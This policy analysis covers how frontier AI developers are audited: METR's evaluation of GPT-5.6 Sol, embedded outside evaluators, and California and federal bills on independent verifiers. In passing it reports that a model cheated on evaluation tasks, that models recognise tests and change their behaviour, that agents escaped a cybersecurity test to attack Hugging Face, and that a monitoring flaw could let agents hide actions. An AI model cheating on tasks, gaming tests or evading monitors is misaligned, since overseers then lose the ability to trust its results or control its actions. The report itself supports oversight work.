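| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if cheating counts as success, and 60 per cent (three out of five) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating. The first figure suggests a horizon below 20 hours, and the other two suggest a horizon above it. Discarding attempts also leaves less evidence. In METR's case, it left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

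METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well have been sound, but another evaluator could not reproduce it by following a formula.

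Suppose a developer promised to hold back any model with an estimated time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that limit if cheating counted as failure, but exceed it under either of the other rules. An auditor could not say whether the developer had kept its promise unless the framework specified the rule. Picking a rule now would also be risky for a standard-setter. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly.

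### Why process can come first

Evaluators can agree on process without settling that question. A standard could require them to choose the scoring rule before testing, report how often the model cheated, give the result under each reasonable rule, and keep the transcripts so others can rescore them. METR's post already gives the results under all three rules. These requirements would still be useful if the next model cheated differently, but a fixed horizon or scoring formula might not be.

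NIST, the US standards agency, has taken a similar approach in its plan for a preliminary standard on testing AI systems. It proposes a general framework for choosing testing methods and does not expect to prescribe particular ones in detail, because they are changing too quickly.

Auditors can follow good process and still rely on a test that measures the wrong thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside a test's exact settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. Mallen still thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for very long-term goals, so the science can support some conclusions.

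METR considered the open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If later models cheated much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. It said that evaluators could not settle this through ordinary pre-release testing, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### What outsiders could do inside OpenAI

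In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work as well as its findings.

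OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the scope. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the model they used belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack. The investigators needed AI help because they had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review. They described their AI agents as "often-unreliable", so a standard for this kind of work would have to specify how people should check an AI system's reading of the evidence.

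The investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then to supply a more complete set of transcripts. They ended up with six days and a stronger report. This is good evidence for learning by doing, because nobody drafting a standard beforehand would have known how much time or data such an investigation needed.

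OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they noted. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. Financial auditors presumably feel similar pressure to keep a client happy, but they rarely disclose it in their reports.

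METR has since asked for more. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running the models involved, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.

In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but only for three weeks and on one system.

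OpenAI received a 61-page report from the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted. This is a serious limit because readers can't allow for gaps they don't know about.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation had a similar weakness. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR said there was an informal understanding that the review concerned confidentiality, and that METR had not changed its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An auditor under the Illinois Act would be in a stronger position, because the developer must publish the report and may redact it only for listed reasons.

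### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Access also depends on whether a developer's staff feel able to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment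 to safety* (2026). He denied sharing intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual".

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said they had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. They denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said they remained committed to working with outside assessors.

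OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, employees who work with an auditor need to know in advance what they may share. An auditing standard could require the developer and auditor to agree on these rules in writing, name the staff who may speak, and provide a quick way to settle disputes. It could also require the auditor to report any dismissal that might have affected the evidence.

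### Embedded evaluators at the end of 2026

In September, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It linked the agreements to the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the president, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

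| Evaluator | Main task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, on agreed models and periods |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
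| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the best documented. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest candidates.

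Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An auditor could use a similar rule. The developer's confirmation would resemble the written assertion that accountants obtain from management, and readers could learn of any refusal.

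The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they give evaluators much less access than employees have, and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This matters for Illinois because the evaluators will gain experience of deep access without practising the compliance audit that the Act requires. Transluce may come closest to such an audit in early 2027, when it plans to examine how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release models.

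Anthropic has offered broader access to an evaluator with closer commercial ties. According to CNBC (2026), it is bringing in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and paying for their work directly. Accenture also has a deal with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Anthropic says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It is also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own funds.

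### Whether evaluators have the capacity

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. But funding is growing quickly. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

The Apollo project gives a rough idea of how much staff time in-depth work requires. Six people working for four months is 24 person-months, so doing the same at five developers would take ten people a year. The field could probably manage that, but Apollo is examining only four claims about how models behave, and an Illinois auditor also has to cover security, governance and public statements. The same experts are in demand for tests before each launch, and California's SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verification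 organisations by January 2028.

Small evaluators also have to protect developers' secrets and contain the models they test. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had acted beyond the intended limits during tests by two outside partners. A standard written by evaluators would therefore need strict rules for evaluators themselves.

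### Ties to developers

METR says it accepts free computing power from AI companies but no payment. In a report quoted by NPR, it disclosed that the free computing power and its work with unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its own people have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, thinks such connections are hard to avoid because anyone with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the developers.

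Paying evaluators normal fees would create a different problem, because they would depend on a few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A specialist whose only work was auditing five frontier developers for equal fees would get 20 per cent from each. They suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, which is realistic but also convenient for evaluators. A large accounting firm's audit fees from each developer would easily stay below the usual limit, though its consulting deals with developers might raise other concerns.

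### Signing the opinion

Evaluators are used to reporting findings with many caveats. METR could publish three estimates and decline to choose between them, but an Illinois auditor has to say whether the developer "substantially complied", and the lead auditor has to sign the report. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, but METR was assessing an argument about risk, not giving an opinion on whether a company had obeyed a law. They also accept that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

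Legal risk could also deter evaluators. A developer might sue over an unfavourable report, and a small nonprofit has much less money to defend itself than a large accounting firm. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, but Illinois's audit clause includes no such protection.

They also suggest that professional services firms and evaluators could work together, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole report. An accounting firm could contribute its experience with evidence and audit opinions while an evaluator tested the models. But the lead auditor would decide what to test. If the accounting firm led the audit and only checked whether the developer's safety committee had approved the safeguards, it might never ask the evaluator to try to bypass them.

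## The case for a public body that writes or supervises the standards

Accounting firms and evaluators both have useful experience, but either would be writing the rules for its own work. Some legislators and researchers would therefore give the job, or at least the final say, to a public body. That body could write the standards itself, approve standards written by others, or only decide who may audit. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues for a standing body in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The group warns that technical requirements in a statute can become obsolete before anyone applies them, whereas a standing body can keep revising its standards.

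California and Congress have both worked on such designs. California enacted SB 813 in September 2026, but after legislators had removed the standards commission proposed in earlier versions. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require organisations that assess the largest developers to hold a licence. In each case, the developer would still choose its own auditor.

| Design | Who writes the standards | Who picks the auditor | Who can discipline the auditor |
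|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Nobody named; developers write their own frameworks | Developer | Nobody named |
| SB 813, June 2026 version | A seven-member state commission | Developer, if it wants an audit | The state, under the commission's procedures |
| SB 813 as enacted | Each auditor proposes its own methods; a state agency sets criteria for designating auditors | Developer, if it wants an audit | The agency, by ending the designation |
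| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | Nobody named for audit methods; a federal official sets minimum requirements for frameworks | Developer | Nobody named |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment of the largest developers | Each licensed organisation proposes methods, and a federal official approves them | Developer | The federal official, by revoking the licence |

### How California lost its standards commission

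California legislators first proposed a public body in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required audits and given a state board a role in the rules for them. Auditors would have known whose rules to follow, which the Illinois Act leaves open.

According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the original 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general accredit private organisations to set the standards. Developers that met those standards would have gained protection from lawsuits.

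By June 2026, the bill called for a state commission, the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, to write the rules. The governor would have appointed five of its seven members: one from a larger AI business, one from a smaller AI business, an academic with experience in AI safety, a representative of civil society, and a representative of workers. The other two seats would have gone to the attorney general and the president of the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants.

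The commission would have written two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would have described what an AI system needed to satisfy state law. An advanced safety standard would have gone well beyond this, covering whether the developer's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate given the possible harm. Illinois has no equivalent of the advanced standard, because its auditors measure developers against the developers' own promises. The commission could also have tested standards in voluntary pilot programmes and considered standards submitted by independent experts.

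In July, the bill's author agreed to change the accountancy seat. The committee proposed replacing the board's president with a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession" and has experience of providing assurance on AI. The change would have added more relevant knowledge, but it would also have replaced a regulator of accountants with someone whose profession hoped to sell the audits. The profession and the two AI businesses would together have held three of the seven seats.

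Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both kinds of standard. Newsom signed what was left on 9 September.

#### What the enacted law does

SB 813 as enacted requires California's Government Operations Agency to set out, by 1 January 2028, how an auditor can apply to be designated an independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO must have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods for doing so. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it wants to use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, including for conflicts of interest, poor documentation, misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

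The agency must convene working groups to gather views on "the identification of standards". The groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, and the agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature. But the law doesn't require the agency to write standards of its own. It also states that developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

Illinois therefore requires audits but does not oversee the auditors. California will oversee some auditors, though audits there are voluntary. The two laws could still work together, because a California designation would be useful evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires of auditors. An auditor that lost its designation would also find it harder to persuade the Illinois attorney general that it was competent, even though Illinois does not require the designation.

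However, California's application rules are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so there may be no designated IVOs when developers choose their first auditors. Each IVO must report a summary of its standards and methods to the agency and the legislature every year, though it doesn't have to publish it. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after the IVO's designation, which will probably be too late to influence the first Illinois audits.

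Accountants lost their seat when the commission disappeared, but they kept some influence. The agency must consider standards from auditing and assurance organisations and, where practicable, align its own criteria with existing professional standards. The AICPA's attestation standards are an obvious candidate. Evaluators can cite a different provision, which directs the agency to consider best practices published by AI auditors and independent experts.

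#### The register of auditors

SB 813's author meant it to work alongside AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill for a register of AI auditors. SB 813 would have supplied the standards and picked the most capable auditors as IVOs. The July version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the enacted version has no such condition.

A register lets the public see who is auditing and lets the state remove an auditor. Developers can also take a designation as a sign that the state considers the auditor good at assessing AI risks. A register would add most for evaluators, who have no licence to lose, because licensed accountants already answer to the Board of Accountancy. But the Board regulates them as accountants, and its licence is little evidence that someone can judge a test for dangerous abilities.

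### Objections to the commission and its replacement

The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the seven commissioners under SB 813 could not have enough expertise. That was a fair criticism, because the bill covered AI in healthcare, finance, transport and many other fields. It would be much weaker against a body that dealt only with the safety frameworks of a few frontier developers.

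The Chamber also asked whether the commission would have to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act, which sets rules for notice, public comment and court review. If not, it said, the commission could create something close to regulation without the usual checks. The committee's staff suggested that working groups could draft each standard and the state could adopt it through the ordinary rule-making process. This would have answered both objections, but the standards would have taken longer to produce.

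TechNet worried instead that each state would define best practice differently. Ohio was considering its own IVO bill, and Connecticut had proposed a pilot. California was also considering two companion chatbot bills that would have the attorney general set professional standards for auditors. A developer could then face several sets of rules for much the same work. A shared public standard-setter would reduce that problem, so TechNet's objection is stronger against separate state bodies than against public standard-setting in general.

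#### Why the Business Software Alliance still objected

The day after legislators removed the commission, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, wrote to the bill's author. It welcomed the change but still opposed the bill as premature because California had not decided which uses of AI needed an outside audit or what an audit should examine.

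Its letter also criticised the lack of minimum qualifications for IVOs. The bill required the agency to consider whether an applicant had technical expertise and could manage conflicts of interest, but did not require a track record, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. This criticism also applies to the enacted law. However, the agency can set such requirements itself, and strict ones at the start might have excluded most evaluators. Few have long experience of such audits because not many have taken place.

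The alliance wanted governments to rely on international standards bodies, noting that the main ISO/IEC committee on AI had already published more than 20 standards. It also recommended impact assessments and risk management programmes instead of third-party audits. These measures might improve a company's own decisions but would not give the public an independent check on whether it kept its promises. The international standards would help more, although ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known of them, lets each organisation decide how much risk it will accept.

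#### The legal status of "identified" standards

The alliance's best objection concerns lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant under the law but not conclusive. The alliance complained that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard, by what process, or how a court should decide whether the standard applied to the system in question. The enacted text keeps the phrase without explaining it.

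A court could read it in at least two ways. Perhaps only standards that come out of the working groups' process count, because the groups help with "the identification of standards". But another provision requires the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards from auditing bodies, government agencies and others. A developer could then argue that an audit under the AICPA's attestation standards counted as soon as the agency had listed them, even if nobody had checked whether they suited AI safety.

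Auditors whose standards clearly counted would have something valuable to sell, because a developer facing a large claim would want to show the jury a favourable audit. The agency could avoid much of the uncertainty by publishing a list of identified standards and stating what each is suitable for. The June version would have required the commission to publish similar information about its own standards, including which types of AI system and which state laws each applied to.

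The alliance also feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice, because a company without one might look careless. It asked legislators to specify that lacking an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The enacted law protects companies from liability based solely on failing to comply with a standard, but it has no equivalent rule for lacking an audit. Supporters of audits might welcome this indirect pressure to get one, but a developer that buys an audit mainly for use in court would have little reason to choose a demanding auditor.

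### Licensed verifiers in the federal bills

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year. The IVO would have checked whether the developer complied with the law and whether its framework and safeguards were good enough.

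Its successor is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. It separates the two tasks. Every large frontier developer would need a yearly compliance audit, but only "very large" ones would need an IVO to assess whether their safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, its group had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

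#### The compliance audit

Much of the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit comes from Illinois, including the report's contents and the ban on payments that depend on the result. The Act replaces "generally accepted auditing standards" with "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which avoids the accountants' term and the argument over whether it has its usual meaning. But there are no generally accepted approaches for AI safety either, and the compliance auditor would not need a licence.

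The bill also improves on Illinois by directing a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Auditors would have better criteria if those requirements stopped developers from making vague promises. The Under Secretary could also set formats and procedures for the audit reports, although the bill does not expressly require rules for collecting evidence or choosing samples.

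#### The IVO assessment

An organisation applying for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. IVOs could therefore use different methods, but a public official would have approved each one and could set minimum requirements for all.

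The official would have to revoke the licence if an IVO departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence from the AI industry, or continued to use methods that technology had made obsolete. An IVO could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The June draft had no exception to this rule, but the FRONTIER Act would let an IVO keep its licence if it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had not made. This change is sensible because an auditor shouldn't lose its licence for giving an accurate warning.

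The developer and the Under Secretary would receive each report at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the final wording before the government saw it. The government could also see the unredacted report and its supporting evidence on request, and could order an extra assessment to check earlier findings. Illinois officials have no similar power over their auditors' work.

The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. This addresses the complaint that developers cannot hire auditors who do not exist. Developers would have less room for delay than under NetChoice's proposal, because a public official has to issue the licensing rules within 180 days. But the bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, so a reluctant official could still delay the duty.

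#### What counts as acceptable risk

IVOs would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Every IVO would have the same goal, but its judgment would depend on numbers that nobody can estimate well.

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion but might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the expected loss only if the probability of the catastrophe is below 0.5 per cent. An IVO that put the probability at 0.1 per cent would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and approve the safeguards, while one that put it at 1 per cent would calculate $100 billion and reject them. Experts could easily differ tenfold on the probability of an event that has never happened.

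The definition also permits more risk when a model is more useful. That may be reasonable for society as a whole, but many of the people exposed to a catastrophe would not be those who gained most from the model. The Under Secretary could make assessments more consistent by setting rules for estimating probabilities and harms. Without such rules, the IVOs would have to choose the methods themselves, much as auditors in Illinois will have to decide what "substantially complied" means.

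#### Protection from lawsuits

A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, small evaluators might refuse the work, since claims from one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the immunity would remove the fear of being sued for carelessness, so IVOs would have to be kept careful mainly by the threat of losing their licences. The immunity might not stop a developer from suing over an unfavourable report, because such a claim would not arise from a catastrophe.

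#### Where the federal proposal stands

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let more protective state laws survive, but that she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The revision would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

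Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing and would reject federal rules that prevent states from going further. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the new session opens on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Illinois developers therefore cannot count on having a federal standard-setter before their first audits.

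### Private regulators under a public licence

The IVO proposals draw on an idea that Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". She developed it with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and their paper *Regulatory Markets* applies it to AI. A government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each regulator writes its own detailed rules, and AI developers have to buy oversight from one of them. The government checks the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator that does badly.

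Dean Ball, a policy writer, has proposed a voluntary version called "private governance", which he likens to bank supervision. Developers could opt into oversight by a government-authorised private body, which would check whether they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from some lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. Fathom turned this approach into model legislation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says developers would gain a trusted signal and greater legal clarity.

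The main argument for these proposals is that governments know less about frontier AI than the companies building it, and that detailed rules go out of date quickly. Competing private bodies could try different methods, learn from one another and change faster than a regulator. In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) praised the bill for setting one public goal without fixing one testing method in law.

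Fathom wants verification to be more ambitious than the Illinois audit. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of the people who developed Fathom's model describes verification as a "crash test" of the product rather than an audit of whether a laboratory kept its word. This would address the biggest gap in the Illinois Act, which is that a developer can pass by following a weak framework. But crash tests depend on an agreed way to crash a car and measure the damage, and Fathom acknowledges in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that independent AI evaluation is still a young field.

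Verifiers are also hard to hold to account for results when the bad result is rare. Suppose a careless verifier approves models that together have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99 to the power 10, or about 90 per cent. If none occurred, the careless verifier would look as good as a careful one and might be cheaper. A government that waited for a disaster before revoking a licence would probably act far too late.

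The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this, because the Under Secretary could order extra assessments and revoke a licence over inadequate safeguards before any catastrophe occurred. Smaller incidents would also provide evidence. But the Under Secretary would need enough technical staff to recognise bad work, and one reason for using private regulators was that governments lack such staff. Supervising requires less expertise than writing every rule, but it still requires a good deal.

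### Who should hire the verifier

The most direct criticism of these proposals, from an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law and AI also carries, is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that demanded more testing could lose clients to a more lenient one, so competition might lower standards instead of improving them.

People often cite credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Investors relied on those ratings, and regulators had written them into their rules. An official certificate from an independent verification organisation (IVO) could similarly encourage courts and customers to trust a weak assessment because the state had licensed the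 IVO.

Fathom replies that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate. That should deter the worst verifiers, but it gives them no reason to do more than the licence requires. A government could address the incentive more directly by assigning verifiers to developers or paying verifiers from a shared fund. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding, while SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act let developers choose and pay their verifiers.

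The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a financial reason to inspect developers carefully and charge riskier ones more. Its auditors would be working for a company that wanted accurate findings.

Insurers may not want the business, however. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how insurers are pulling back from AI risk and lack the data on past losses they need to set prices. CSIS recommends that governments license IVOs and that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses too large for private insurers. If taxpayers covered losses above a certain amount, insurers would have less reason to prevent the largest losses, which safety frameworks are supposed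 to address.

Insurance would therefore work better alongside audits than in place of them. An insurer would need to know how a developer tests its models in order to set a premium, and an auditor could provide that information. The insurer could also reject reports from auditors it considered lenient, which would give developers a reason to hire stricter ones.

Connecticut's new pilot may provide early evidence about licensed verifiers. It lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certification would help companies in court but not fully protect them. If companies mostly choose the least demanding IVO, the critics will have a stronger case. To find out, the department will need to compare the IVOs' methods as well as count their clients.

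### A permanent board for audit standards

David Manheim and colleagues, in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), propose a board to develop auditing methods and standards and keep them up to date, a narrower job than that of most of these bodies. They argue that publishing more standards without such a board can do harm, because organisations produce inconsistent documents that others ignore. They draw on experience from aviation, nuclear energy, medicines and financial accounting.

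This proposal fits the gap in Illinois better than a general AI commission would. A board for auditing standards would not need to understand every use of AI, which the Chamber feared SB 813's commission would have to do. It could ask accountants how to collect evidence and evaluators how to run and interpret tests, then settle any disagreements between them. It could also answer practical questions, such as whether an auditor must repeat some of the developer's tests, without first deciding how dangerous a model may be.

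Several AI companies agreed to develop standards among themselves when they signed the White House accord in September 2026. They know their own systems best and could probably agree on standards quickly. But they would be writing the rules for their own audits, and the accord is voluntary. An independent board could start from the companies' work, provided it could reject or change their proposals and publish its reasons.

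A board would need to see how audits went wrong to improve the standards. The redacted Illinois reports would give it only part of that information. Without a right to examine auditors' working papers, the board would have to rely on auditors and developers to volunteer their mistakes.

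## What happened when accountants wrote the rules of financial auditing

In 1941, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began requiring auditors to declare that they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". Nobody had yet written those standards down. The accountants' national body did so more than seven years later, and the profession kept control of the standards until Congress created a public board in 2002.

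Illinois has used the same phrase in a similar situation, so this history is the closest precedent for its audit clause. It supports much of what the critics predict, because the SEC deferred to the auditors, whose first text lasted for decades. But the SEC also pushed the profession in ways that nobody in Illinois has clear authority to copy.

### Compulsory audits without agreed methods

After the stock market crash of 1929, some people wanted the government to audit public companies. Leading accountants successfully opposed this, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 instead required audits by independent accountants, but also limited the profession's control over accounting standards.

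Even the criteria for these audits were unsettled. The SEC Historical Society's *I am very much afraid it is difficult to name many principles* takes its title from a 1937 remark about how few accounting principles were generally accepted. The SEC also made little attempt at first to prescribe how much work an auditor should do, relying instead on the procedures the profession announced and on auditors' legal liability for bad work.

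The accounting profession had published advice for auditors since 1917, at the request of the Federal Trade Commission, and in 1934 it recommended a standard form of audit report. But the advice left out a check that later proved very important.

### The McKesson & Robbins fraud

McKesson & Robbins was a large drug company run by Philip Musica, a twice-convicted felon living under a false name. He and his brothers produced paperwork for sales that never happened. When the fraud came to light in December 1938, about $20 million of the company's $87 million in assets turned out not to exist.

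Much of the missing value was inventory. Auditors at the time did not generally watch a company count its goods. They accepted management's written statements about quantities, saying they were not qualified to identify or measure the goods. TIME's *ACCOUNTING* observed that once accountants had passed their examinations, their work was "virtually unregulated by law" and they chose their own methods.

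This is the best evidence in this history that quality can suffer when practitioners set their own methods. The auditors' customary approach had a gap that a dishonest company could exploit, and the gap was closed only after a scandal. An auditor of an AI developer would leave a similar gap by accepting a memo as proof of a safety test without looking at the raw results.

In May 1939, about five months after the fraud emerged, the council of the American Institute of Accountants, the forerunner of the AICPA, adopted two new procedures. Auditors would attend the stocktaking and write directly to a company's debtors to confirm what they owed, wherever this was practicable and reasonable. Some auditors had already done both, but usually by special arrangement with the client or when a particular case seemed to need it. The Institute's *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) reprints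 the final version of the procedures.

The Institute's committee insisted that existing methods had proved sufficient "with very few exceptions" and warned that the new checks would cost businesses more. It also softened its proposal. In May, it wanted auditors to disclose any new check they had skipped. By September, it had decided that they need not disclose a skipped check if it had been impracticable and they had satisfied themselves in some other way.

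### The SEC's rule of 1941

The SEC held its own hearings, and the full report ran to 501 pages, according to a summary by the SEC (1940). On 5 February 1941, it changed its rules on audit reports. The text appears in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). From 1 March, an auditor had to:

- Describe the scope of the audit, name any normal procedure omitted for a significant item, and give the reasons.
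- State whether the audit followed "generally accepted auditing standards applicable in the circumstances".
- State whether the audit omitted any procedure that the auditor personally considered necessary.

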